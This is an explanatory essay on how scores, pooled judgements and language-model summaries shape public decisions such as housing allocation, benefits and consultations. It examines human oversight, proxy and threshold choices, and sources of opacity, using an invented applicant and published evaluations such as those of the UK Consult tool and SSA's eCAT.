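# Opaque Decision Tools and the Loss of Human Judgement: Support, Replacement and Accountability

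## What aggregation tools are and how people work with them

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals, employers and lenders often hold more information about a person than one official has time to read, and many of them use software to condense it. An aggregation tool combines many inputs (data about a case, or several people's judgements) into one score, ranking, recommendation or summary. For example, a judge deciding on parole may get a score for the risk of reoffending, and a housing officer may get a waiting list that is already ranked.

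Some of these tools use machine learning, in which developers derive a program's workings from a large set of examples. Many others simply follow rules that a clerk could work through on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds of tool, because either can determine who gets a benefit or a loan.

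In most of these settings a person still signs the result, which raises the questions of where people take part in the decision, whether their judgement still matters at those points, and who is accountable for the result.

### Scores, pooled judgements and summaries

The most familiar kind of aggregation tool computes a score from data about a case. When someone asks a bank for a loan, software turns the customer's financial history into a credit assessment, and an employee sees that assessment when deciding whether to grant the loan. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) calls such a decision partly automatic, in contrast to a spam filter, which removes messages without human review.

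Other tools pool the opinions of several people. Suppose five interviewers each rate a job applicant from 1 to 10, and the recruitment software ranks the applicants by their average rating. One candidate gets five 7s, and another gets 10, 10, 9, 5 and 1. Both average 7, so they appear together in the list, although one interviewer gave the second candidate the lowest possible rating.

The newest kind is a summary that a language model writes from many documents. A caseworker who inherits a family's file of sixty letters, assessments and visit notes can ask for a one-page summary to read before the first meeting. The page still combines many inputs into one output, even though it gives no number or recommendation, and the caseworker may never read what it leaves out.

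### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

Tools also differ in how they combine inputs. With a fixed rule, people write down in advance how each input counts. Many American housing services have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which gives points for answers about housing history, disability and so on, and adds them up to a total from 0 to 17. Anyone with the answer sheet and the scoring key can recompute the total. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) gives the cut-offs: people who score 8 or more have priority for permanent supportive housing, a score of 4 to 7 leads to a short-term rent subsidy, and people who score below 4 qualify for services only.

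To build a statistical model, developers run a program on old cases with known outcomes to work out which features went together with the outcome, and how strongly, instead of assigning points by hand. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced the VI-SPDAT with such a model in August 2020. The Allegheny Housing Assessment uses county records of health care, jail bookings, child protection and earlier homelessness. It estimates how likely a person who stays unhoused for the next 12 months is to have a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits or another spell of homelessness, and produces a score from 1 to 10. According to the county's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the developers trained the current version on assessments made between January 2016 and June 2024.

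A score of this sort is a statement about how often things happened to similar people. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026), in *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, reports that among people in the top tenth of scores, 29% went on to have a mental health inpatient stay and 46% had four or more emergency visits. So most people in the highest-risk group did not have the inpatient stay. The department also gives a general measure of accuracy, the AUC: the chance that the model ranks a person who later suffered the harm above a person who did not. A coin flip would manage 50%. The department's table puts the model between 66% and 72% for the four harms, against 52% to 59% for the old questionnaire. (A later page of the same document gives 74% to 84% for the model and does not explain the difference. All of these are the county's own figures.)

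A language model is a statistical model too, fitted by its developers to a very large body of text so that it produces a likely continuation of any passage it receives. Given sixty documents and an instruction to summarise them, it produces text that reads like a summary. Two runs on the same file can produce different summaries. The caseworker also has no scoring key that would show why an assessment from March got a full sentence and a complaint from April got none. This is one form of opacity, which means that a given person cannot find out how a result came about or who shaped it. A fixed rule can be just as opaque to somebody who never sees the key.

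### One application, from record to appeal

Ruth Calder, an invented applicant, is 54 and has slept in her car since she was evicted. She asks her town, also invented, for a supported flat, which is a subsidised home with a support worker. The town's scoring resembles that of American counties, and its letters and appeals follow English guidance.

Calder is the decision subject, the person the town decides about. The decision is the result that changes her position, in this case whether she gets a flat. A recommendation proposes a result to whoever has to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book-length preprint, separates four stages: prediction (she will probably end up in hospital), recommendation (house her first), decision (someone adopts the recommendation) and execution (the flat goes to her). Zuiderveen Borgesius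 uses "decision" more broadly, for any output of a computational procedure, so the bare score would already be a decision.

The process starts when an intake worker asks Calder a few screening questions and presses a button, and the software fetches her data from the town's databases. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes roughly this routine in an unnamed US county. Calder went to an emergency room four times last winter, but the hospital is outside the town's area, so the databases have no record of the visits. Calder could mention them at this point if she knew that they counted, or the intake worker could ask.

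When the software returns a score, such as 6, people have already shaped it by choosing which harms to predict and which records to use. Workers can also respond to the score once they see it. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, they could run an alternative assessment, based on the applicant's own answers, if they thought the score misjudged someone. They had to use this assessment for anyone with less than 90 days of data. In rare cases, they could file a request for priority when neither score seemed right. The alternative assessment has its own weakness, at least in Allegheny County, where the Department of Human Services reports an AUC of 55.3% for further homelessness, which is close to chance, and 70% or more for the other three harms.

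Officials then set a threshold. Calder's town offers flats to people who score 8 or above, because a manager calculated that there would be roughly enough of them to fill the flats expected to fall vacant that year. With more flats, the manager might have chosen 6, and Calder would have had an offer with the same life and the same record. Such shortages are common. In 2019, Allegheny County assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, while about 800 units came free. Officials also decide what a score is used for. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the Los Angeles housing authority now uses the VI-SPDAT score to determine eligibility and no longer to rank people.

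Calder's file then reaches a housing officer, who is the reviewer, the person responsible for checking a tool's output before it takes effect. The officer can confirm the refusal or override it, which means replacing the tool's output with a different result. Allegheny County says that its score only ranks people, that a coordinator remains responsible for each referral, and that staff can take a case to a conference with colleagues when the score doesn't fit what the person has told them. Officers with the same formal power to override may work very differently. An officer who weighs the 6 against everything else in the file uses the tool as decision support. If he follows the 6 whatever the file contains, the tool has replaced his judgement, even though his name is on the form. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, makes replacement more likely.

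The town then writes to Calder. The UK government's guidance for English housing authorities, *Allocation scheme management*, requires a written notice when an authority finds someone ineligible or not qualified, with clear grounds based on the facts of the case. If the drafter writes only "Your assessed priority is too low", Calder has nothing to dispute. She would quickly challenge a letter that said "we found no emergency hospital visits in the past year". English applicants may also ask which facts the authority has taken into account, which would show Calder that her visits were missing.

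The last stage is the appeal. Under the guidance, 21 days is a reasonable time to ask for a review, and eight weeks is the suggested time for completing it. The review should be carried out by an officer senior to the original decision-maker, or by a panel that includes nobody involved in the first decision, and the reviewing officer should consider new information from the applicant. An applicant who still disagrees can go to the Local Government Ombudsman or seek judicial review. Applicants can also challenge the ranking itself. *Challenge a council waiting list decision*, advice from the English housing charity Shelter, includes the wrong priority on the register among the grounds for a review. Calder sends in the hospital's letter. The senior officer can now correct the record and run the score again, or set the score aside and decide on the evidence. Calder may get her flat either way,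 but a person judges how badly she needs it only if the officer sets the score aside.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe people as in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each case. A person on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results. Calder's officer is in the loop if no refusal can go out until he signs it. He would be on the loop if refusals went out after two days unless he stopped them. The manager who picked the threshold and the councillors who look once a year at who got flats are over the loop.

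Darapaneni and colleagues describe a typical failure for each position. People who approve every case start to rubber-stamp once the volume grows, people who monitor lose their vigilance, and people who review totals learn too late that an individual was harmed. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the three positions according to the stakes.

The image is loose. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a sharper test based on what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output could take effect, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If the output would take effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, they are on the loop and act as a switch. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. Baum and Laux have no separate category for people over the loop. They count periodic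 reviews, and limits that someone sets in advance and can revise, as further forms of being on the loop.

Their test gives an odd result for ranked lists. Suppose Calder's town drops its threshold and, as Allegheny County does, has a coordinator fill each vacancy from the top of the list. For the person who gets the flat, the coordinator is a gate, because nobody moves in without a referral. But Calder can stay halfway down the list without anyone approving it, so for her the process runs by default and the coordinator is at most a switch. Saying that a human makes the final decision is therefore rather misleading for people who don't get housing, though it is accurate for those who do.

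Everyday use of the phrase "human in the loop" hides such differences. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that it covers anything from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end, to close interaction throughout. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the metaphor does more harm than good. They compare its use to greenwashing because it lets people present a system in the best light without saying what the human in it does. Their criticism seems right when the phrase is used alone, but it is weaker once somebody specifies which person can do what, and at which step.

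Human oversight requires more than having a person in the loop. It means monitoring a system, evaluating its outputs and intervening where necessary. Following earlier research, the EDPS adds that oversight works only if the person has a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. For Baum and Laux, someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

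Oversight also happens at more than one level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital where software reads scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading corrects that patient's report, while a governance committee that notices a run of wrong readings can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. Each level can catch problems that the other would miss. An officer reading Calder's file might well ask about hospital visits, but a yearly table of results would never show that hers were missing. If the databases leave out everyone who uses the hospital across the boundary, each officer sees one puzzling case at a time, and only someone looking at the totals can see that there are dozens.

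## The human choices inside a score, a pooled judgement or a summary

Ruth Calder's score of 6 depended on people's choices about which harms to predict, which records to use and what the software does when a fact is missing. People also set the weights, the threshold and the categories of result. Most of them have never met an applicant, and few would say that they decide anybody's case.

Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020), in an essay for the Polish digital rights organisation Panoptykon, describe an invented data scientist, Jasmine, whose hospital has 50 places on a support programme and more than 1,200 patients. The managers want a model to pick the neediest, but they can't say whether that means the sickest patients, the elderly, or people with no family to look after them. Jasmine insists that the doctors settle the definition, because a model needs an unambiguous one. She also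 asks which errors the hospital most wants to avoid and which data her team may use. Once somebody turns each answer into a formula, it no longer looks like an opinion.

Foryciarz and colleagues conclude that there is a human decision behind every biased result. That is true in the sense that somebody chose to use the data and the model. But a developer who unknowingly uses a flawed dataset hasn't chosen the flaw, and the difference matters when people assign blame.

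### What the tool predicts

Developers cannot measure qualities such as "need" or "dangerousness" directly, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the decision is about. A tool meant to predict crime, for example, usually predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

The best-known study of a badly chosen proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). They examined a commercial tool that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital they studied, patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could compare the actual health of patients with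 the same score.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The developers had left race out of the inputs. The gap arose because the tool predicted each patient's cost, and American hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

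The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Choosing to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Cost was the wrong thing to predict for a programme meant to help the sickest patients, although hospitals record it carefully and a programme meant purely to save money might reasonably use it. No test of how accurately the tool predicted cost would have revealed this problem.

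### Which facts count, and what happens when one is missing

Once they have a target, developers choose the inputs. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial set of tools that estimates the risk of reoffending. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and states, lists some of the questions it uses, including what grades a defendant usually got at school and how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The company that owns COMPAS acknowledges that such answers correlate with poverty and unstable housing.

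An input can improve a prediction and still be a bad reason for a decision. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire doctors use to judge whether a patient is likely to misuse painkillers, gives points for a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse before adolescence. *Supervising Automated Decisions* objects that people should, where possible, have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing well, and nobody chooses to be abused as a child. The objection is persuasive when the score leads to a burden, such as the loss of pain relief. It is weaker for benefits, because an illness Calder never chose should move her up the list.

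Developers also choose whose data to learn from. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives two medical examples. Doctors use formulas to set doses of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. Researchers developed these formulas mostly on groups that were more than 95% white European, and the resulting doses are too low for Black patients, putting them at risk of strokes. Hospitals rank patients for liver transplants by a score based on studies that either didn't report sex or had about 70% men. A woman on the waiting list has a 19% higher risk of dying than a man with the same score.

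Even a well-chosen input may be missing for a particular person, and the software then has to put something in the gap. Take Calder's four unrecorded emergency visits and suppose, to keep the sums simple, that each visit adds half a point. If the programmer treats a blank as zero, Calder keeps her 6. If he fills it with the average for all applicants, say two visits, she gets 7. With the true number she would get 8, and a flat. The programmer could also have the software refuse to produce a score until someone has asked her. Each option is easy to program, and the cheapest is usually to count a blank as zero, which favours people whose lives are well documented. (Filling gaps with averages can be just as harmful: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread people's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, is the notorious case.)

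### Weights, thresholds and categories

Suppose a council scores applicants for home help from 0 to 10 on mobility need and cognitive need. Applicant A scores 8 for mobility and 2 for cognitive need because she can hardly walk but manages her own affairs. Applicant B scores 4 and 7 because he walks fairly well but forgets to turn off the stove. The council multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and helps everyone whose total is at least 5.

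| Weight on mobility | Weight on cognitive need | A's score | B's score | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 | A only |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | Both |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 | B only |

With the first set of weights, A's score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and B's is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9. The two people are the same in every row. If *w* is the weight on mobility and the rest goes to cognitive need, A's score is 2 + 6*w* and B's is 7 − 3*w*, so A gets help whenever *w* is at least one half, and B whenever it is at most two thirds. Medical knowledge can't settle whether the right weight is 0.4 or 0.7, because that depends on how bad it is to be stuck in a chair compared with being unsafe in one's own kitchen, but B's letter will give only his score of 4.9.

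Adding the numbers up is also a choice. It lets a low number on one scale offset a high one on the other. Under equal weights, an applicant with 9 for mobility and 0 for cognitive need scores 4.5 and gets no help. A council that ranked applicants by their worst problem would put her near the top. Real assessments involve similar choices, such as Australia's aged care tool, which uses a formula to turn an assessor's answers into a level of support.

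The weights in a statistical model depend on what the developers told the program to predict and which cases they gave it, as the two versions of the hospital model showed. The weights look like discoveries because the program finds them in old cases.

A threshold divides people who may be almost identical, and it determines which mistakes the organisation will make. In an invented example, 100 of the 1,200 patients at Jasmine's hospital need the programme. A high cut-off might select 50 patients, 40 of whom need it, and miss the other 60 who do. A lower one might miss only 15, but it would select 150 patients, including 65 who don't need the programme. Foryciarz and colleagues cite the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's point that nobody can minimise both kinds of error and maximise accuracy at the same time. A data scientist can show the hospital this trade-off but has no special authority to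 settle it.

Someone also has to name the groups above and below the cutoff and decide what action follows for each. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, Webster created the Opioid Risk Tool to identify patients whom doctors should watch more closely during treatment. Some doctors instead use a high score to refuse or stop the treatment. Both uses rely on the same questions and points, and a doctor can't tell from the label "high risk" which use Webster intended.

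### How to combine several people's opinions

Pooling judgements also involves a human choice, because someone has to decide how to combine the ratings. Two job candidates tied on the average, one with five 7s and the other with 10, 10, 9, 5 and 1. The second would have won by 9 to 7 on the median, which is the middle rating. Ranking them by their lowest rating would have put the first far ahead.

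The problem is more serious when people have to agree on reasons as well as a result. Suppose three judges hear a housing appeal. By law, the applicant gets the flat if and only if she has lived in the area long enough and has a serious medical need.

| | Lived in the area long enough? | Serious medical need? | Should she get the flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
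| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Two of the three judges think she has lived there long enough, two think her need is serious, and two would still refuse her. She gets the flat if the court votes on each condition and applies the law to the answers, but not if it votes directly on the result.

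Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) considered voting rules that accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give every person the same influence, and settle each question in the same way, using only people's opinions on that question. They proved that when the questions are linked as they are here, no such rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

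Any court or panel must therefore give up one of those demands, and there are decent reasons for either choice. A vote on the conditions gives the applicant a decision with reasons that fit it, which she can challenge on appeal. A vote on the result respects what most of the judges think should happen and is harder to manipulate. If Judge 2 knows that the court will vote on the conditions, he can get the refusal he wants by pretending to doubt how long she has lived in the area, since Judge 3 doubts it too.

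Panel software rarely offers anyone an explicit choice between voting on the result and voting on each condition. A form with a single box for "approve" or "refuse" commits the panel to voting on the result, while a form with a box for each condition may commit it to voting on the conditions. The person who designed the form may well have thought only about keeping it short.

### Language-model summaries of public consultations

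The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a portion of the responses, list the common themes, and then mark which themes each response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to do much of this. It proposes themes from all the answers to a question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model assigns themes to each response. Ministers then learn which themes came up most often.

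*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), written by the team that built Consult, reports the tool's first test on a live consultation, which the Scottish Government held on the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the responses between them. Each response came with Consult's themes already ticked, and the reviewer corrected the ticks where necessary. The reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases.

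The evaluation also reports an F1 score, which allows for partial agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and the tool assigns only A. The tool's one theme matched the reviewer's, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of the reviewer's themes, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is two thirds in this example. The average over the Scottish responses was 0.76. In an earlier, unpublished test, the F1 score between two people who labelled the same responses was 0.81.

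Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned them. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. Consult was especially poor with views that didn't fit the agreed list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", because the respondent had given a reason and Consult had recorded none. Some uses of "Other" were slips or a way to file negative comments, but some reflected gaps in the list. When reviewers went back to these responses, they often found that Consult's original, longer list of themes had covered them. The tool and the officials had dropped those themes while shortening and editing the list.

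On average, the ranking of themes hardly changed after the corrections, as Makinson and colleagues stress. But on the one question for which they print the full counts, the top two themes swapped places. Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B had 329 and A had 250, so a minister who asked for the public's main reason would have heard a different answer. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

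All these agreement figures have a weakness, because the reviewers were correcting the tool's work instead of starting from nothing. The median check took 23 seconds. Much of that speed is explained by the many short responses, and reviewers did spend longer on the long ones. Still, people who see a box already ticked may leave it ticked when they wouldn't have ticked it themselves.

The same weakness affects a larger test on the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The headline claim of the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) is that Consult agreed with reviewers more closely (F1 of 0.816) than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.710). But the two figures come from different phases of the test, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between those phases. The two reviewers in the first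 phase had also both started from the themes Consult had ticked, which by itself makes the tool look more reliable than the people. Suppose Consult ticks A and B, and both reviewers keep those ticks, but one adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer's F1 with the tool is 0.8, while their F1 with each other is only 0.67.

The annex's results for responses that came through a campaign website are harder to explain. In the first phase, the F1 was about 0.46 and 0.42 between Consult and the reviewers, and about 0.48 between the reviewers themselves. In the second phase, Consult's figure rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI takes this as encouraging but gives no reason for the rise. A measure that can almost double between two rounds on the same campaign depends heavily on how the round is run, so it would be unwise to rely on any single figure.

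The benefits evaluation checked whose views might be left out. Reviewers chose "None of the above", the label for substantive points missing from the list, for 4.41% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition, 4.39% from people who didn't, and 5.8% from those who preferred not to say. This is reassuring about disability and health, the one characteristic compared here, but a view held by only a few dozen people could still be missed without noticeably changing these percentages.

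The government used Consult again for the Independent Water Commission, a review of how England and Wales regulate water companies. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. If 22 hours was the total, they had under two seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample. The press release also says that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores in the notes are a fairer comparison and show a much smaller gap. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82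 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

Some of the most important choices in that exercise were about how to count and read the responses, not about the language model. On the question of who should decide the priorities of the water system, the Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 14,756 responses in its interim summary, of which 13,268 came through a joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The percentages for each theme treat every response alike, so that campaign supplied nine tenths of the result. Officials could have reported the campaign separately, as they did for questions where its wording differed. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies and regulators, according to the final summary by the Independent Water Commission (2025). Both arrangements are defensible, but someone who reads only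 "mentioned in 46% of responses" won't know about them.

A better test of the software would have people label the responses without seeing its output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, describes such a blind comparison of the department's own tool, as well as a live trial in which reviewers could see and amend its labels. The department concludes that the tool is accurate. According to Highways Magazine, the tool looks for rare themes as well as the main ones, which is at least an attempt to address the weakness that the Scottish test exposed.

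A prose summary is harder to score than a checklist because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) evaluated 18 language models on summaries of public opinions, with paid volunteers as judges. It reports that people's perception of such summaries is highly subjective, and that the difficulty of getting enough human judgements is a bottleneck.

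Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human summaries also leave things out. Officials who work by hand usually draw up themes from a sample of responses, whereas Consult uses all of them. The two people in the earlier test chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. Some Scottish reviewers thought the tool made them less likely to read their own expectations into the answers. Officials reviewed all 800 responses about the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* both manually and with AI, and still warned that the summary didn't reflect every point.

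The reply shows that a human summary would also be incomplete, but it is less convincing as a claim that people and the tool make the same omissions. Six reviewers have different habits, which partly cancel out, while one tool may misread the same theme in the same way thousands of times. On the Scottish question with the full counts, theme A alone accounted for more than half of all the removals. A repeated error is also easier to correct than six people's scattered ones, provided that somebody checks enough responses to notice it. The government has promised that officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them, but the Scottish reviewers, who had checked every response, said they would rather not check them all next time.

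## What makes a decision process opaque, and to whom

A minister who reads a summary from Consult can't see which themes officials dropped while shortening the list, but the officials know because they did the shortening. Calling a process opaque therefore makes little sense without saying to whom and about what. One person may follow the arithmetic but not know who did what, while a colleague may have the opposite problem.

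### Four sources of opacity

In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why people can't understand systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical knowledge to read code. And some machine-learning models are so large and complex that even an expert with full access can't turn their calculations into reasons a person can understand.

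Secrecy can make even a simple tool opaque. Foryciarz and colleagues point out that many systems known for biased results used methods that a statistician could interpret fairly easily. They also describe iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked to see the project's ethics assessment, but the authorities refused because they considered it commercial information. Nobody had offered a technical reason why outsiders couldn't inspect the software.

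Owners also defend secrecy as a way to stop people from gaming a system. Foryciarz and colleagues reply that a system people can game is often badly designed. That is plausible for a housing score, since officials can check whether an applicant went to hospital, but less so for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs would help fraudsters avoid them.

Training can partly make up for a lack of technical knowledge. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, distinguishes a reviewer's task of understanding an output from that of evaluating it. Ruth Calder's housing officer can learn in five minutes that Calder's score of 6 is out of 10 and that offers start at 8. Evaluating the score is much harder. Barot notes that to propose a better one, a reviewer would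 usually have to repeat the inference that produced it, and with a complex model training can't make that possible.

An incomplete record is a fourth source of opacity, in addition to Burrell's three. Even when everybody understands the tool, a decision process can be opaque because nobody wrote down who chose, changed or checked what. This source affects different people, and the table gives the typical position of each.

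| Source of opacity | Decision subject in the dark? | Reviewer? | Manager? | Court? | Developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Until it orders disclosure | No |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Usually | Usually | Usually | Without an expert witness | No |
| Scale and complexity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Incomplete record | Yes | About earlier steps | Often | Yes | About how others use the tool |

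For anyone trying to find out who shaped a decision, the record of what each person did matters most. Suppose Calder's town publishes its code, teaches every officer statistics and replaces the model with ten questions and a points table. These changes deal with secrecy, ignorance and complexity, but without a record Calder still can't find out who set the threshold at 8, or whether the officer opened her file before he signed the refusal.

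Now suppose instead that the town keeps a model nobody can interpret, but also keeps a good log. The log shows that a manager set the threshold in March to match the expected vacancies, that the software found no hospital data for Calder, and that the officer confirmed the refusal 40 seconds after opening her file. She would not learn how the model weighed her circumstances, but she would know whom to ask about what. (A log has limits too. It can prove that an officer clicked, and perhaps how fast, but not that he thought about the case.)

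### How eCAT shapes an examiner's reasons

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work. Its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) is a program for the examiners who make the first decision on a claim. SSA's regulations require examiners to follow five steps, asking in order whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work, has a severe impairment, has an impairment that meets or equals one on an official list, could still do her old job, and could do any other job. The examiner stops as soon as one step settles the claim. eCAT takes the examiner through these steps on a series of screens and then produces a Disability Determination Explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

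What an examiner sees in eCAT depends on what they have already entered. *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) reports that if an examiner enters that a claimant is working, eCAT shows a series of questions about work, and otherwise it follows another path. Users liked this guidance, especially for new staff, because it made steps hard to miss. They also asked for an alert when entries in different sections conflict about whether a claimant is working.

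Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, is more worried about the lines of reasoning that the software doesn't offer. The screens determine the order in which examiners consider evidence and their options at each stage. If the law permits a line of reasoning but eCAT makes it practically unreachable, the explanation doesn't mention it. A judge can ask why the examiner rejected an argument, but has no reason to ask about one that never came up. The judge also can't tell whether the examiner or the software left it out.

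Talbert's main example is Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, one of the rules SSA uses to combine a claimant's remaining capacity for work with age, education and experience. In version 9.0 of eCAT, SSA reconfigured the software to stop examiners from inadvertently using this rule to direct a decision, meaning to settle it on the rule alone. SSA did not change the regulation. This shows that an agency can change how examiners reason in every case at once. It is a weaker example of a hidden change, since "inadvertently" suggests that SSA was preventing a mistake. The contents page of SSA's own manual, *Medical-Vocational Guidelines*, also openly lists an entry on using Rule 204.00 as a framework, meaning as a guide.

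There is also evidence that eCAT made decisions easier to follow. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) describes a survey of 75 judges and attorney advisers about the explanations, to which 52 responded. Of these, 36 found the documentation sufficient and 28 thought it an improvement, while another eight partly agreed that it was. But the investigators asked whether respondents could follow the steps the examiner took. A judge can honestly say yes without noticing the steps the software ruled out, so the survey doesn't answer Talbert's point.

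One respondent complained that it was hard to tell whether a medical consultant or an examiner working alone had written the assessment of a claimant's health. The difference mattered because a judge had to treat a consultant's assessment as a medical opinion but could give no weight to an examiner's.

SSA's newer Disability Case Processing System partly closes that gap. SSA's *General* (2025), an update to the manual's instructions on medical evaluations, drops the references to eCAT and explains how to use the newer system's form. Only a medical or psychological consultant may sign the evaluation, and the system adds the signer's specialty and the date. Because an examiner may still help to complete the form, a judge can see who takes responsibility for the assessment but not necessarily who wrote it.

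### Readable rules and published models

A claimant can look up eCAT's five steps in the regulations and understand them, but still not know which questions the software presented to the examiner about her. Calder's town has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Half a point for each emergency visit" is an easy rule to apply, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the town counts only visits to hospitals inside its boundary.

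Publishing a statistical model leaves similar gaps. If the town put its whole model online, a statistician could find the line that sets the threshold at 8 and confirm that Calder falls below it. But the code would not show that a manager picked 8 by counting empty flats. Readers would probably think the threshold was a finding about how much need is serious, and the manager's successor might think so too.

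US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend what to do with people in immigration custody. Talbert recounts that ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations, which one study estimated cut releases by half. ICE made the change in the software's configuration, without the public notice and comment that US agencies normally need for a binding rule. Someone at ICE therefore affected thousands of cases through a choice that was not a decision in any individual case.

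Talbert wants agencies to disclose which options their software closes off, in what order it presents things, and which parts of it shape the official record, but he doesn't ask them to publish source code. Foryciarz and colleagues likewise think that the public needs to understand the designers' choices, assumptions and trade-offs, but not every step of the machine learning. This is a sensible priority, and easier than making a neural network intelligible. To help someone like Calder, though, agencies would also have to disclose who made each choice and when.

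### The Explainability Thesis

It is a further question whether institutions should use a tool at all if nobody can explain its results. According to the Explainability Thesis, which philosophers discussed in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2023, they shouldn't do so for decisions with serious consequences. The case for this kind of view can be reconstructed in three premises and a conclusion:

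1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone owes her the reasons for it, in a form that she can check and dispute.
2. The institution can give her those reasons only if somebody there can find out why the result came about.
3. When an opaque tool settles the result, nobody there can find that out.
4. So the institution should not let an opaque tool settle serious decisions.

The most important moral consideration is the duty to give reasons, whether or not the law also imposes one. Calder's case shows the appeal of this duty, because she can't dispute her refusal until she knows that the town thinks she never went to hospital. A lottery is a counterexample. If 20 equally needy people want one flat, the town could fairly draw lots, and it would then have no reason to give Calder for her losing. It could still explain why it held a draw and let her check that nobody rigged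 it. The duty therefore seems to depend on what the institution claims. If the town tells Calder her need is a 6, it owes her an explanation of how it judged that.

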